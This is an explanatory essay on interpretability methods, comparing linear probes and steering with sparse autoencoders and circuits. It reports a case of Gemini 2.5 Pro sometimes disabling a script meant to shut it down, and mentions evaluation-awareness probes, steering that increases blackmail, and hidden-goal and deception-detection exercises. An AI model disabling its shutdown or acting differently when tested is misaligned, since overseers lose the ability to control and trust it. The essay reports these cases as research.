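# Linear Probes and Steering versus Sparse Features and Circuits as Evidence in Interpretability

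## How researchers read and change a model's internal states

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Most recent work concerns large language models, which predict how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers in such a model, and no engineer decides what any of them is for. A researcher who wants to know whether the model represents the mood of a film review, or the fact that a prompt is a test, has to look for it in the numbers the model computes as it processes the text.

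*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it, or they can break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. Those who start from a concept mostly use linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal numbers, and steering, in which they shift those numbers and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Those who start from the parts mostly train sparse autoencoders, which yield candidate features without any labels, and then trace how the features act together in a circuit. Researchers disagree about which kind of result is better evidence that a model represents something and acts on it.

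The answer matters for claims that developers already make about their own models. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic built a linear probe for "evaluation awareness", ran it while testing whether its Mythos model would cheat, and concluded that the model recognised the test between 8 and 17% of the time. If the model did recognise those tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But the probe may have responded to something else, such as a stilted style common to test prompts, in which case the percentage is little evidence of how often the model recognised the test. The same doubt applies to a feature that somebody has named "deception" after looking at twenty texts.

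### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

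Layers do not replace the list they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream and described it as a channel through which all layers communicate. After layer $\ell$ the stream holds

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Delta h^{(k)},$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the initial list for the token and $\Delta h^{(k)}$ is whatever layer $k$ added. An activation from layer 20 therefore mixes the contributions of twenty layers. It also has no special axes. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the 17th number in the list to mean anything by itself.

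The researcher has to choose a token position as well as a layer. In most language models, information flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activation at "bar" cannot reflect which meaning is intended, because the words that determine it come later. Many probes read the last token because only its activation can reflect the whole text.

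### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis says that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space, which need not line up with single coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, where each $W_i$ is the direction for one concept and $x_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. The stronger a concept is, the further the activation lies along its direction. The best-known illustration is older than large language models. In some systems that assign a vector to each word, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

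One reason to expect linear encodings is that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so the next layer can read a direction in a single step, while a nonlinear encoding would take several. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used a simplified mathematical model to show that the next-word objective and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together favour linear encodings. They confirmed some of the predictions on the language model LLaMA-2.

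The scope of the hypothesis is less clear. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are represented as directions, from a strong version, in which all are. They cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. They support the weak version with the successes of linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, so it would be circular to use the hypothesis as a reason to trust those methods. Both camps assume something like the weak version, but they disagree about how to find the directions and what finding one proves.

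### A probe and a steering vector in two dimensions

In an invented example, a model's activations have only two numbers, and the concept is "this text is about cooking". A researcher runs the model on cooking texts and other texts, then averages the activations for each group. The average is (4, 1) for the cooking texts and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (3, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0).

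A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along that direction, here simply its first number, and compares the result with a threshold. Halfway between the two averages is 2.5, so the probe classes (3.2, 0.5) as cooking and (2, 6) as something else. In practice researchers often fit the probe by logistic regression, which gives a probability:

$$P(\text{cooking}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

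With weights $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2.5$, an activation on the threshold gets a probability of 0.5, and the average cooking text gets about 0.82. Fitting sets $w$ and $b$ to match the labels as well as possible, so the direction of $w$ can differ somewhat from the difference of averages.

Steering uses the same direction to change the model's activations. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the activation before the later layers process it. Adding 3 times the direction moves the average non-cooking text from (1, 1) to (4, 1), the average for cooking texts. The researcher then checks whether the output turns to food. Adding 10 times the direction gives (11, 1), far from either average. Researchers can also remove the direction, but this can overshoot. Deleting everything along (1, 0) moves the average cooking text from (4, 1) to (0, 1), past the non-cooking average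 of (1, 1). Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, though possibly through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### Testing on fresh data

The threshold of 2.5 separates the texts used to choose it, but that is weak evidence. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, even a random one, provided the points do not all lie in one hyperplane. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, in which they train the probe on some of the labelled texts and score it on the rest.

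A held-out test exposes a probe that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a quirk of the whole dataset. If all the cooking texts came from recipe sites, a probe that detected numbered lists and quantities in grams would pass easily. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as kitchen scenes from novels together with chemistry protocols full of quantities in grams. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such tests because high-dimensional activations contain so many accidental correlations that a probe could pick up. Passing one still shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it.

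Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for cooking gives three cooking texts scores of 5, 4 and 2, and two other texts scores of 3 and 1. Of the six ways to pair a cooking text with another text, the cooking text scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a probe with a high AUROC can still give many false alarms at the threshold its users chose.

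### Superposition

Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. Listing every direction the model uses would avoid this limit, but it is hard because there may be far more directions than dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store many more concepts than they have dimensions, which causes some interference among the concepts.

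Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network. They trained it to pass five properties of the input, some more important than others, through a bottleneck of two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour's direction. This overlap is tolerable because two neighbours seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

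*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores concepts as directions from the further claim that a linear readout can recover them. It finds that a model can store exponentially many concepts even if both claims are true. Superposition would explain why single neurons, the units inside a layer, so often respond to several unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

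If the earlier two-dimensional model uses three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), then the activation (3, 4) has more than one exact description. It is 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, and it is also 5 of the third alone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of strength, the first description has a penalty of 7, the second has a penalty of 5, and every mixture of the two falls in between, so minimizing the penalty selects the description that uses only (0.6, 0.8).

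The cooking probe classifies (3, 4) as cooking because the first number is above 2.5, but the sparsest description of (3, 4) does not include the direction (1, 0). Researchers have to read the text to find out which result is right, because geometry alone cannot determine it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns such a dictionary of directions from a large store of activations, while the language model itself stays fixed. It has two parts and a training objective:

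$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into $z$, a much longer list with one strength for each dictionary entry. The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by multiplying each of the dictionary's directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its strength and adding the results. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and its second adds up the strengths, which penalizes using many entries. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

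This penalty also shrinks the strengths that stay above zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the lowest-loss reconstruction of (3, 4) in the example uses the third direction at strength 4.9 instead of 5. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths, and an autoencoder with a JumpReLU function leaves any value above a learned threshold unchanged.

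Each dictionary entry is a sparse feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the loss rewards accurate rebuilding and few active entries, but doesn't measure whether the entries are meaningful or match the structure in the model. The rebuilding is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, and GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE's features also depend on its training texts. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

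Researchers can steer with a sparse feature by fixing its strength at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen encode the activation, change that one strength, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. This adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation, so raising the third feature from 5 to 10 moves (3, 4) to (6, 8). The operation is the same as in ordinary steering, but the direction comes from the autoencoder.

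### Naming features and tracing circuits

Training gives features numbers but no names, and there are far too many for people to inspect by hand, so a language model usually names them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the basic method in *Position*. Researchers give a language model texts on which the feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask what the active ones have in common. To grade the answer, a language model marks other texts for the proposed concept, and researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. Their examples of labels from published work include "Arabic text", "citations in scientific papers" and "Byzantine Empire", the last for a feature that is active on mentions of the empire in English, French and Spanish.

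A circuit is a proposed set of components or features, and the connections among them, that together produce some behaviour. Researchers pick a task, find the components that matter for it and try to describe what each contributes. The standard tool is patching. For example, they record an activation while the model processes "the capital of Italy is", insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is", and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. A good circuit should reproduce the full model's behaviour on the task and include all the important components but no unnecessary ones. The components were originally whole layers or parts of layers. More recent work uses sparse features, and attribution graphs show the connections among them for a single prompt.

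### Labels first or names after

Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to a probe and an output of an SAE. The researcher must specify a probe's concept before starting, so a held-out test can show that the probe predicts the label incorrectly. An SAE can find a concept nobody thought to look for, but researchers name a feature only after seeing where it is active, and usually after choosing which of many thousands of features to examine.

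The mathematics of probes and SAEs differs much less. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels", and the cooking example supports this. If one entry of a JumpReLU encoder has the weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 2.5, it is active on exactly the texts that the probe classes as cooking. The procedures can also overlap. Jørgensen and Hansen name their features by checking which feature best predicts the tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, rather than by asking a language model. Circuit research normally begins with a task that a person has defined, so it also relies on prior concepts.

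The remaining difference between probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is when the label is chosen. Researchers chose the label "cooking" before training the probe, and tests on new texts could have shown that the probe didn't match it. An SAE's training objective doesn't involve cooking, and a person or a language model labels the feature after training. Researchers can check that label with the same held-out and out-of-distribution tests they use for probes, but it remains untested until they do.

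## The case for probes and steering

The case for probes rests on choosing the label before the test. With steering added, supporters can put the argument in five premises and a conclusion:

1. The researcher fixes the concept before seeing any result.
2. The test covers hundreds or thousands of varied, labelled examples.
3. If the direction does not correspond to the concept, it will score badly on those examples, and anyone can see the failure.
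4. The method leaves the researcher few choices, and so few chances to keep adjusting until the result looks good.
5. The researcher can then add or remove the direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.
6. A direction that passes both checks is therefore better evidence that the model represents the concept, and acts on it, than a feature that somebody named after looking at the texts where it is active.

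Premise 4 is about cherry-picking, which is easier with a million features to choose from than with one probe. Premise 5 is included because a prediction test alone cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Representation engineering

Much of this case goes back to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed a contrast from neuroscience. One school explains thought by the connections between individual neurons, and another by patterns of activity across whole populations. The paper placed circuit research in the first school and aimed to apply the second school's approach to language models. The plan was to take a high-level concept such as honesty, find the pattern that accompanies it across the whole activation, and study that pattern without tracing the components that produce it.

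In their basic method, they put texts into a template that asks about the concept and ends with words like "The amount of happiness is", and record the activation at the last token. They pair up the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and take the direction along which the differences vary most. They need labels only to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction means "more". Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough, so the breadth in premise 2 has to come from the test.

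One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Zou and colleagues took the answer each model thought most probable, three LLaMA-2 chat models averaged 32%. Asking the models to rate the truthfulness of each answer raised the average to 47%. Choosing answers by a truthfulness direction raised it to between 57 and 61%, depending on which of three small sets of examples they used to find the direction. The three sets gave similar results and all carried over to unfamiliar questions, which is good evidence of the kind premise 2 describes. But the directions did not reliably beat asking. On the 13-billion-parameter model, one of the three scored 49.6%, against 50.3% for asking.

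Premise 4 holds up less well. In a test of which of two scenarios is more pleasant, accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues used the texts without the template. The researcher also chooses the token, the layer, the pairs and the method for fitting the direction. With so few examples, a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the examples happened to share a superficial trait that dominated the direction. Someone working with an SAE has more choices than this, so the premise still holds as a comparison. But a researcher who tries ten templates and reports only the best one has the problem that premise 4 was supposed to rule out.

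The most instructive result concerns premise 5. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment: predicting the concept from the direction, strengthening or suppressing the direction to change behaviour, removing it to see whether performance drops, and restoring it after complete removal to see whether performance recovers. They ran the first three on the pleasantness of scenarios, fitting the direction in several ways. The direction found by logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, predicted best but had almost no effect on behaviour. A direction taken from the difference between prompts predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference between the two groups' averages did best overall.

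The best direction for reading a concept from an activation can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose the first number in an activation is the amount of cooking in a text plus some unrelated quantity, and the second number is the unrelated quantity alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the amount of cooking exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But more cooking moves the activation along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second number, which doesn't differ between cooking texts and other texts.

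The conclusion in step 6 therefore covers only directions that pass both the prediction test and the intervention test, and in this experiment the most accurate probe did not pass both. Zou and colleagues likewise place more trust in reading methods that also allow control, because these methods provide causal evidence.

### Why decomposition might fail

*Representation Engineering* called for both top-down and bottom-up research. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote that paper, later argued with Laura Hiscott for scaling down bottom-up research and planning on the assumption that it will fail. Their article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, appeared in AI Frontiers in 2025.

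Proponents of probes and steering argue mainly that a language model is a complex system, in which countless components interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add an argument about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, a vastly smaller model could presumably do the same job. So a short explanation has to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

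This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour, and it also applies to probes. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a direction is also only 4,096 numbers, and it too will get rare cases wrong. Someone using a probe can at least count its errors on a test set, but only for the kinds of cases that somebody thought to include.

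Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models largely keep their behaviour when researchers delete entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation matters more than the parts. The residual stream makes this less surprising, since deleting a layer removes only what that layer added to the running total. Zou and colleagues had called such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of how models think, which seems too strong, because a model can compute an answer through a circuit and have backup routes as well. Those routes would make the circuit harder to find but no less real. They would also make some tests of probes unreliable, because removing a direction that the model uses might change nothing.

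The track record of interpretability methods is another argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott list a decade of methods that raised hopes and disappointed. Some, such as heat maps of the image regions behind a decision, are neither SAEs nor circuits, but two cases are more relevant. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset, where it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. And after months of work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers found a set of components for one task that did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Both weaknesses were found by varying the data, which supports testing broadly, whichever approach the research takes.

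### Method minimalism

The other main source for this case is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a team that had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team originally aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks but now considers that goal far out of reach. It recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods that might work, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when those have failed.

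The team gives the example of its investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a series of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

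The team uses proxy tasks to judge whether a method works. A proxy task gives an objective result on today's models and stands in for a goal that nobody can test yet, such as detecting deception in future systems. Success on the task should make the researchers more confident of reaching the goal.

The team came to this view because SAEs had disappointed it. It had hoped an SAE could turn any activation into something a person could read. Through early 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and it found designs that scored better on this measure. The team says it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable. Perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but nobody expected it, and the team could not tell how much error was acceptable or what an SAE could do if the error were somewhat smaller.

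Proxy tasks gave clearer results. Google DeepMind's researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few sparse features would generalize better out of distribution than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, the team's leader, said that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on in a model, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already have a concept in mind.

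### More useful, or better evidence

Supporters of probes and steering often argue that these simple methods are more useful, because they take fewer resources and do better on the tasks people care about. They often combine this with the claim that the methods' results are better evidence about the model. A method could have either advantage without the other.

Most of the DeepMind case supports the first claim. If a probe detects harmful requests better than an SAE does, as it did in one of the team's experiments, a company that wants to block those requests should use the probe. But the probe may have done better by using correlations that the model ignores, so the result is not evidence of what the model uses. The result does count against the SAE in one respect, because if a feature called "harmful intent" predicts harmful intent poorly, the name is wrong or at least incomplete.

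Needing few resources is likewise a reason to use a method, but not by itself a reason to believe its results. The argument from complexity is about where to spend effort. Even if every attempt at decomposition fails, a particular probe may still be tracking something other than the property it was trained to detect.

Only premises 1 to 5 bear on evidence. A researcher might report that an SAE feature has causal effects and that its top examples suggest evaluation awareness. In its post, Google DeepMind's team calls this "worse evidence than" a report that steering with a vector made from evaluation-related prompts increases blackmail. The second report is stronger because it describes behaviour, which people can check whatever they think of features. An SAE feature could meet that standard too, if researchers steered with it and reported what the model did.

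In one such case, the team came across SAE features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made models invent answers about unknown names, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The team concedes in its post that many methods can find a vector that interferes with "I don't know", but it found this one more interesting because it had been found without reference to refusing to answer.

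That qualifies premise 1. Fixing the concept in advance stops researchers from fitting the label to the data, but when they build a vector from prompts chosen to produce some behaviour, it is less surprising that the vector produces it. A direction found by an unlabelled search can be better evidence if it then has a specific effect that nobody selected for.

### When the metric replaces understanding

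Researchers who judge their work by performance on tasks could stop asking whether they understand the models they study. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), by the blogger yogesh, describes two scoreboards, one for learning something real about the model and one for improving a chosen metric. Research that uses a model's internals takes extra work, yet under the pragmatic approach it still has to beat methods that ignore them. On this view, projects survive if they improve the metric, whether or not they teach anyone how the model works.

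The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use one language model to put another's activations into words. Anthropic acknowledges that the description can include structure that is not in the activation. yogesh concludes that the tool does not explain the mechanism and might mislead people who rely on it for monitoring. Losing that explanation would matter beyond pure science. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing why a model behaves as it does can be as important as measuring the behaviour, for instance when a model passes a safety test.

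The DeepMind team answers that proxy tasks can themselves be about understanding. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. Researchers who aim only to explain something don't need to outperform other methods, but they do need to make a prediction that could turn out false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, and test it.

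This answers the charge that the approach leaves no room for understanding, but a task about understanding can still reward something else. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges this problem in the hidden-goal exercise. The investigators' dataset included some plainly suspicious training documents, so a good search tool could make a lot of progress without any insight into the model. The team also warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal might diverge. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but objects that this advice gives no method for noticing when a task has stopped tracking its goal. It is hard to say how often metrics have displaced understanding in practice, since yogesh's argument rests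 mainly on one example.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, objects to judging research by practical targets. Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky, and what he saw changed astronomy. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity in this way, but thinks too many already prefer to. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Galileo's work would have met the team's basic demand, even for purely scientific work, that researchers test their insights against something objective. His observations bore on an open dispute about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and other people with telescopes could check them.

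## The case for sparse features and circuits

Supporters of sparse features want interpretability to find things nobody was looking for, which a probe for a chosen concept can't do. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) object in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that earlier methods fit a model's internals to the researcher's hypotheses, using data the researcher has selected. This works badly when a model does something surprising and nobody can guess how. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), published by Goodfire, a company with a commercial stake in interpretability, adds that methods that need no labels have repeatedly succeeded elsewhere in machine learning as researchers scaled them up.

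Marks and colleagues automatically grouped passages of text by how Pythia-70M, a small language model, responded to them internally, then used a program to trace a circuit for each group. The circuit for what looked like a single skill, predicting the word "to", contained two routes. One feature promotes "to" after words such as "asked", and another promotes it after the object of a verb, as in "direct the user to". A probe trained to predict "to" would have given a single score for both. The program produced thousands of circuits, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an open problem, so it is hard to say how common such cases are.

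### How a model reaches its answer

Supporters also value circuits because they show how a model produces an answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". A probe might detect "Texas" in the activations, and steering might show that changing "Texas" changes the answer, but neither would show that "Dallas" activated "Texas".

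To trace such connections, Marks and colleagues measure each feature's indirect effect on the output. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a feature with strength $a$,

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is "The teacher" and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the feature's strength on "The teachers". The formula gives the change in $m$ when the prompt stays "The teacher" but the feature's strength is set to $a_{\text{patch}}$. A large effect means the feature helps determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are". Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients and keep the features whose effects exceed a threshold. They find the links between features in a similar way.

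"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes two routes in Pythia-70M for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry this information to the end of the clause, where the verb comes. These routes help explain how the model chooses the verb, which an accuracy score does not do. The explanation is partial, however. Some of the circuit's 86 nodes were parts of the model's activations that the SAEs had failed to capture, and when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value, the circuit recovered only 21% of the model's performance on the task.

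### Detailed cases in other sciences

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. This is their reply to the concern that a few well-studied circuits may be a poor basis for claims about language models in general. The discovery of cells led, many decades later, to counting white blood cells in cancer research. The lines in the spectra of chemical elements were a qualitative finding until Bohr connected them to electron orbitals. Olah and his team had tried to give interpretability a similar start in *Zoom In* (2020) by making specific claims about neural networks that others could test. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks networks should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists continue to study, because networks are closed,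 deterministic systems that people built.

These histories include only the observations that held up. Astronomers also drew detailed maps of canals on Mars, which turned out not to exist. Cells became the basis of a science because anyone with a good microscope could find them in other organisms. The argument is a good reason to study single cases closely, but a circuit is strong evidence about models in general only if researchers also find it with other prompts and in other models.

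### Gao's ambition of full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the boldest version of the case. It appeared in December 2025, the same month as Google DeepMind's argument for pragmatism, and sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state, which reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects understanding to last longer than a safety method that works for unknown reasons. He compares relying on such a method to fixing software by switching settings until it works, which leaves the programmer with no idea when it will break again.

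Gao proposes ways to measure progress towards full understanding, though he has no watertight definition of it. An explanation of a feature is good if researchers can use it to predict when the feature is active, and the model performs just as well when they replace the feature's real values with the predicted ones. To test whether a circuit is faithful, they can replace the activations that are irrelevant according to their explanation and check whether performance drops. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that he and others can think of, so they use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, but it also means that researchers can't yet use the strictest tests to compare methods.

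Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as evidence of progress. To explain how a model identifies the indirect object of a sentence, a 2022 study used a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 study explained an existing model. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

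One commenter on the essay objects that full understanding is unattainable. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, that person would have to know all the detail the model has absorbed from the world. Having plenty of time for each question wouldn't help, because being certain of one answer still requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would overturn it. If a well-supported answer is enough, the commenter sees little difference between seeking full understanding and pragmatic interpretability. This objection goes further than Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that no short explanation could capture a whole model, because it applies even to someone who looks up the details one question at a time.

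Gao concedes that fully understanding a model might be impossible, but argues that it is worth trying because success would be so valuable. The objection is convincing against the goal of full understanding. It is weaker against his tests, because a circuit can pass a stricter test of faithfulness even if nobody ever understands the rest of the model.

### When no data isolate the concept

Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits* and leads a safety team at Anthropic, makes a narrower case in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (2025). If people can see a fault in a model's outputs, he expects ordinary training on suitable data to fix it better than interpretability would, so he expects little from steering vectors built from examples of flattery. He thinks interpretability matters more when researchers can't get the data they need.

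Suppose a hospital group wants a classifier for pneumonia, but all its X-rays of patients with pneumonia come from hospital A and all the others come from hospital B. The classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. A held-out test on the same collection would not expose the fault, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Marks's harder example is a model that reports what its evaluators believe instead of what it believes. An honest model would give the same answers to questions the evaluators can answer themselves, and on other questions the evaluators can't tell which response is right.

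The case for probes depends on varied, labelled examples, but the crucial ones are missing when two classifiers agree on every available example and only one works as intended. Marks describes this general problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024) and proposes telling the classifiers apart by examining how each one arrives at its outputs.

### Removing features from a biased classifier

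Marks and colleagues tried this on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The Pythia-70M classifier had mostly learned gender, which it predicted with 87.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for profession.

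Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the sparse features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

For Pythia-70M, the first step gave 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. The table shows percentage accuracy in predicting profession for everyone and for the group with the lowest accuracy, such as male nurses.

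| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT, steps 1–3 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

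With retraining, SHIFT roughly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its correction used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Removing random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. In a rival method, the concept bottleneck, the classifier's only inputs are measures of how closely an activation matches a set of concept vectors. This method did quite well on Gemma without an SAE, so most of the gain was possible without sparse features.

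### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* tests a simpler method, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles, such as "Mr", from the biographies and then trains an ordinary probe on the biased data. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. Those results came from an early layer of Pythia-70M. At the layer Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5%.

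SHIFT itself seems to have relied largely on individual words. Removing only the 10 gender features in the model's token embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. The post attributes this to the dataset being too easy and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

Marks accepted the finding in a reply to the post. He worried that SHIFT might work only where deleting words would work too, and said there was very weak evidence that it works more generally. He noted that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, whereas someone who deletes words must already know which ones to delete. In a separate discussion, Marks maintained that the conceptual argument still holds. He argued that once researchers know about an unwanted concept, interpretability could remove it without labelled data that isolate it, and he thinks almost no other technique has a chance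 of doing so.

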